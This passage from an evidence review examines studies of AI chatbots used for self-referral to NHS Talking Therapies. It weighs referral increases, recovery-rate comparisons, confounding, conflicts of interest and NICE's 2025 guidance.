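| Change among Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Change among Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Change among nonbinary people | +179% | −5% |

Total referrals rose by 17.5% at services that used the chatbot (The Mental Elf reports 15%) and by 6% at those that did not. If referrals to the services with the chatbot had also risen by 6%, those services would have received about 3,500 fewer over the three months. Waiting times did not change significantly.

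The increase among minority groups matters because some of them are less likely to refer themselves. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that in South London, the odds of self-referral rather than GP referral were about a third lower for Black African and Asian people than for White British people. The 179% rise among nonbinary people may involve few individuals.

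This is the best evidence that a chatbot can lead people to seek help. But the services were not chosen at random, and those that bought a chatbot may have been promoting themselves in other ways. All six people who wrote the paper also wrote the study by Rollwage and colleagues, and according to that study, some of its authors developed and sold the product. NICE points out that most of the published research's authors had ties to the company. It doesn't think this invalidates the findings, but it wants independent research.

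The cause of the increase is uncertain too. Habicht and colleagues attribute it partly to the chatbot's empathetic replies. In a separate randomised experiment, they compared the chatbot with an ordinary web form and an interactive chatbot without AI, and the AI chatbot got the best ratings. But participants only imagined that they were referring themselves, so the experiment measured how pleasant they found the process, not whether they would complete a real referral. In comments left after real referrals, some patients said they valued the absence of a human, so privacy or convenience could explain the increase without emotional support.

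### Suitable care and recovery

The earlier study by Rollwage and colleagues followed patients further, comparing 21,568 people who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came to the same nine services by telephone, web form, GP or another route.

| | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the clinician's assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for the assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
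| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Later moved to a more or less intensive treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58.0% | 27.4% |

Some of these differences follow from how the services used the chatbot. They used its PHQ-9 scores to book shorter assessments for milder cases, and they let people who answered all the questions book an appointment at once. Fewer changes of treatment could mean that clinicians more often chose the right treatment to begin with.

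The gap in recovery is implausibly large for a tool that only collects information before the first appointment. Rollwage and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to a route, and they acknowledge that people who refer themselves may be more motivated than people whose GP refers them. They adjusted for severity, but measured it by the level of treatment each patient was assigned, and had no ages or other personal details for the comparison group.

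The study's own data suggest that much of the gap in recovery rates comes from who used the chatbot. A few people referred themselves through it without completing the clinical questions, and 46.9% of the 153 who finished treatment recovered, compared with 58.7% of those who had answered everything. Rollwage and colleagues conclude that the extra information helped clinicians. That may be true, but it can't explain why people who didn't complete the questions still had a recovery rate almost 20 percentage points higher than people who came by other routes.

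They reply that services with the chatbot also improved their overall recovery rates compared with similar services, which would not happen if the chatbot merely attracted patients who were going to recover anyway. But the chatbot seems to bring in new patients, and if these are less ill than the rest, a service's recovery rate will rise without any individual patient doing better. Chatbot users received slightly less intensive treatment on average, which suggests milder problems.

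Even a real benefit would not show that emotional support works, because Rollwage and colleagues describe their chatbot as friendly but not optimised to express compassion, and much of the information it collects comes from standard questionnaires. The comparison also tested an older version of the chatbot. According to NICE's *Assessment report overview of digital front door technologies* (2025), the company has compared the current version only with its predecessor, not with other ways of making a referral.

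NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (July 2025) allowed services to use Limbic Access and a similar chatbot from Wysa for three years while more evidence is collected. NICE does not expect the chatbots to affect patients' outcomes directly, but thinks they could indirectly if better information leads to better treatment decisions. Clinicians still make the diagnosis, but some of the experts NICE consulted worried that the software might present information selectively and lead clinicians to the wrong diagnosis.

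### Trials of therapy chatbots

Several randomised trials have measured whether people's symptoms improve after using a mental health chatbot, but these chatbots offer exercises, advice or comfort as a treatment. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial with 76 people waiting for Talking Therapies, two-thirds of whom received Wysa's support chatbot. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount with the chatbot (2.62 points) as without it (2.59). However, 30 people were lost to follow-up, so the trial could have missed a real effect. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* also tests chatbots for self-care.

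Such a trial varies the support that people get after someone has identified their problem, so it tests whether the support helps, not whether assessment by chatbot leads to better care than a form does. Wysa sells chatbots for both assessment and support, so readers could easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

None of the trials described here, and none of the 18 studies in Morales Gil and colleagues' review of research up to May 2025, tested assessment by randomly assigning people to a chatbot conversation or a form and then following their health. One of the reviewed studies followed 34 users of an assessment chatbot for a month and found no significant change in anxiety or depression after two weeks, but it had no comparison group.

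*Improving the time-efficiency of initial mental health assessment (triaging)* comes closer. It randomised 377 patients whose GPs had referred them to a public mental health service. One group reported their symptoms online before a clinician telephoned them, and the other had only the call. The main outcome was the length of the call, not the patient's health. Of the 125 patients in the online group whose assessment was completed, the analysis could include only 81, mostly because clinicians had not used the patients' online reports in the assessment.
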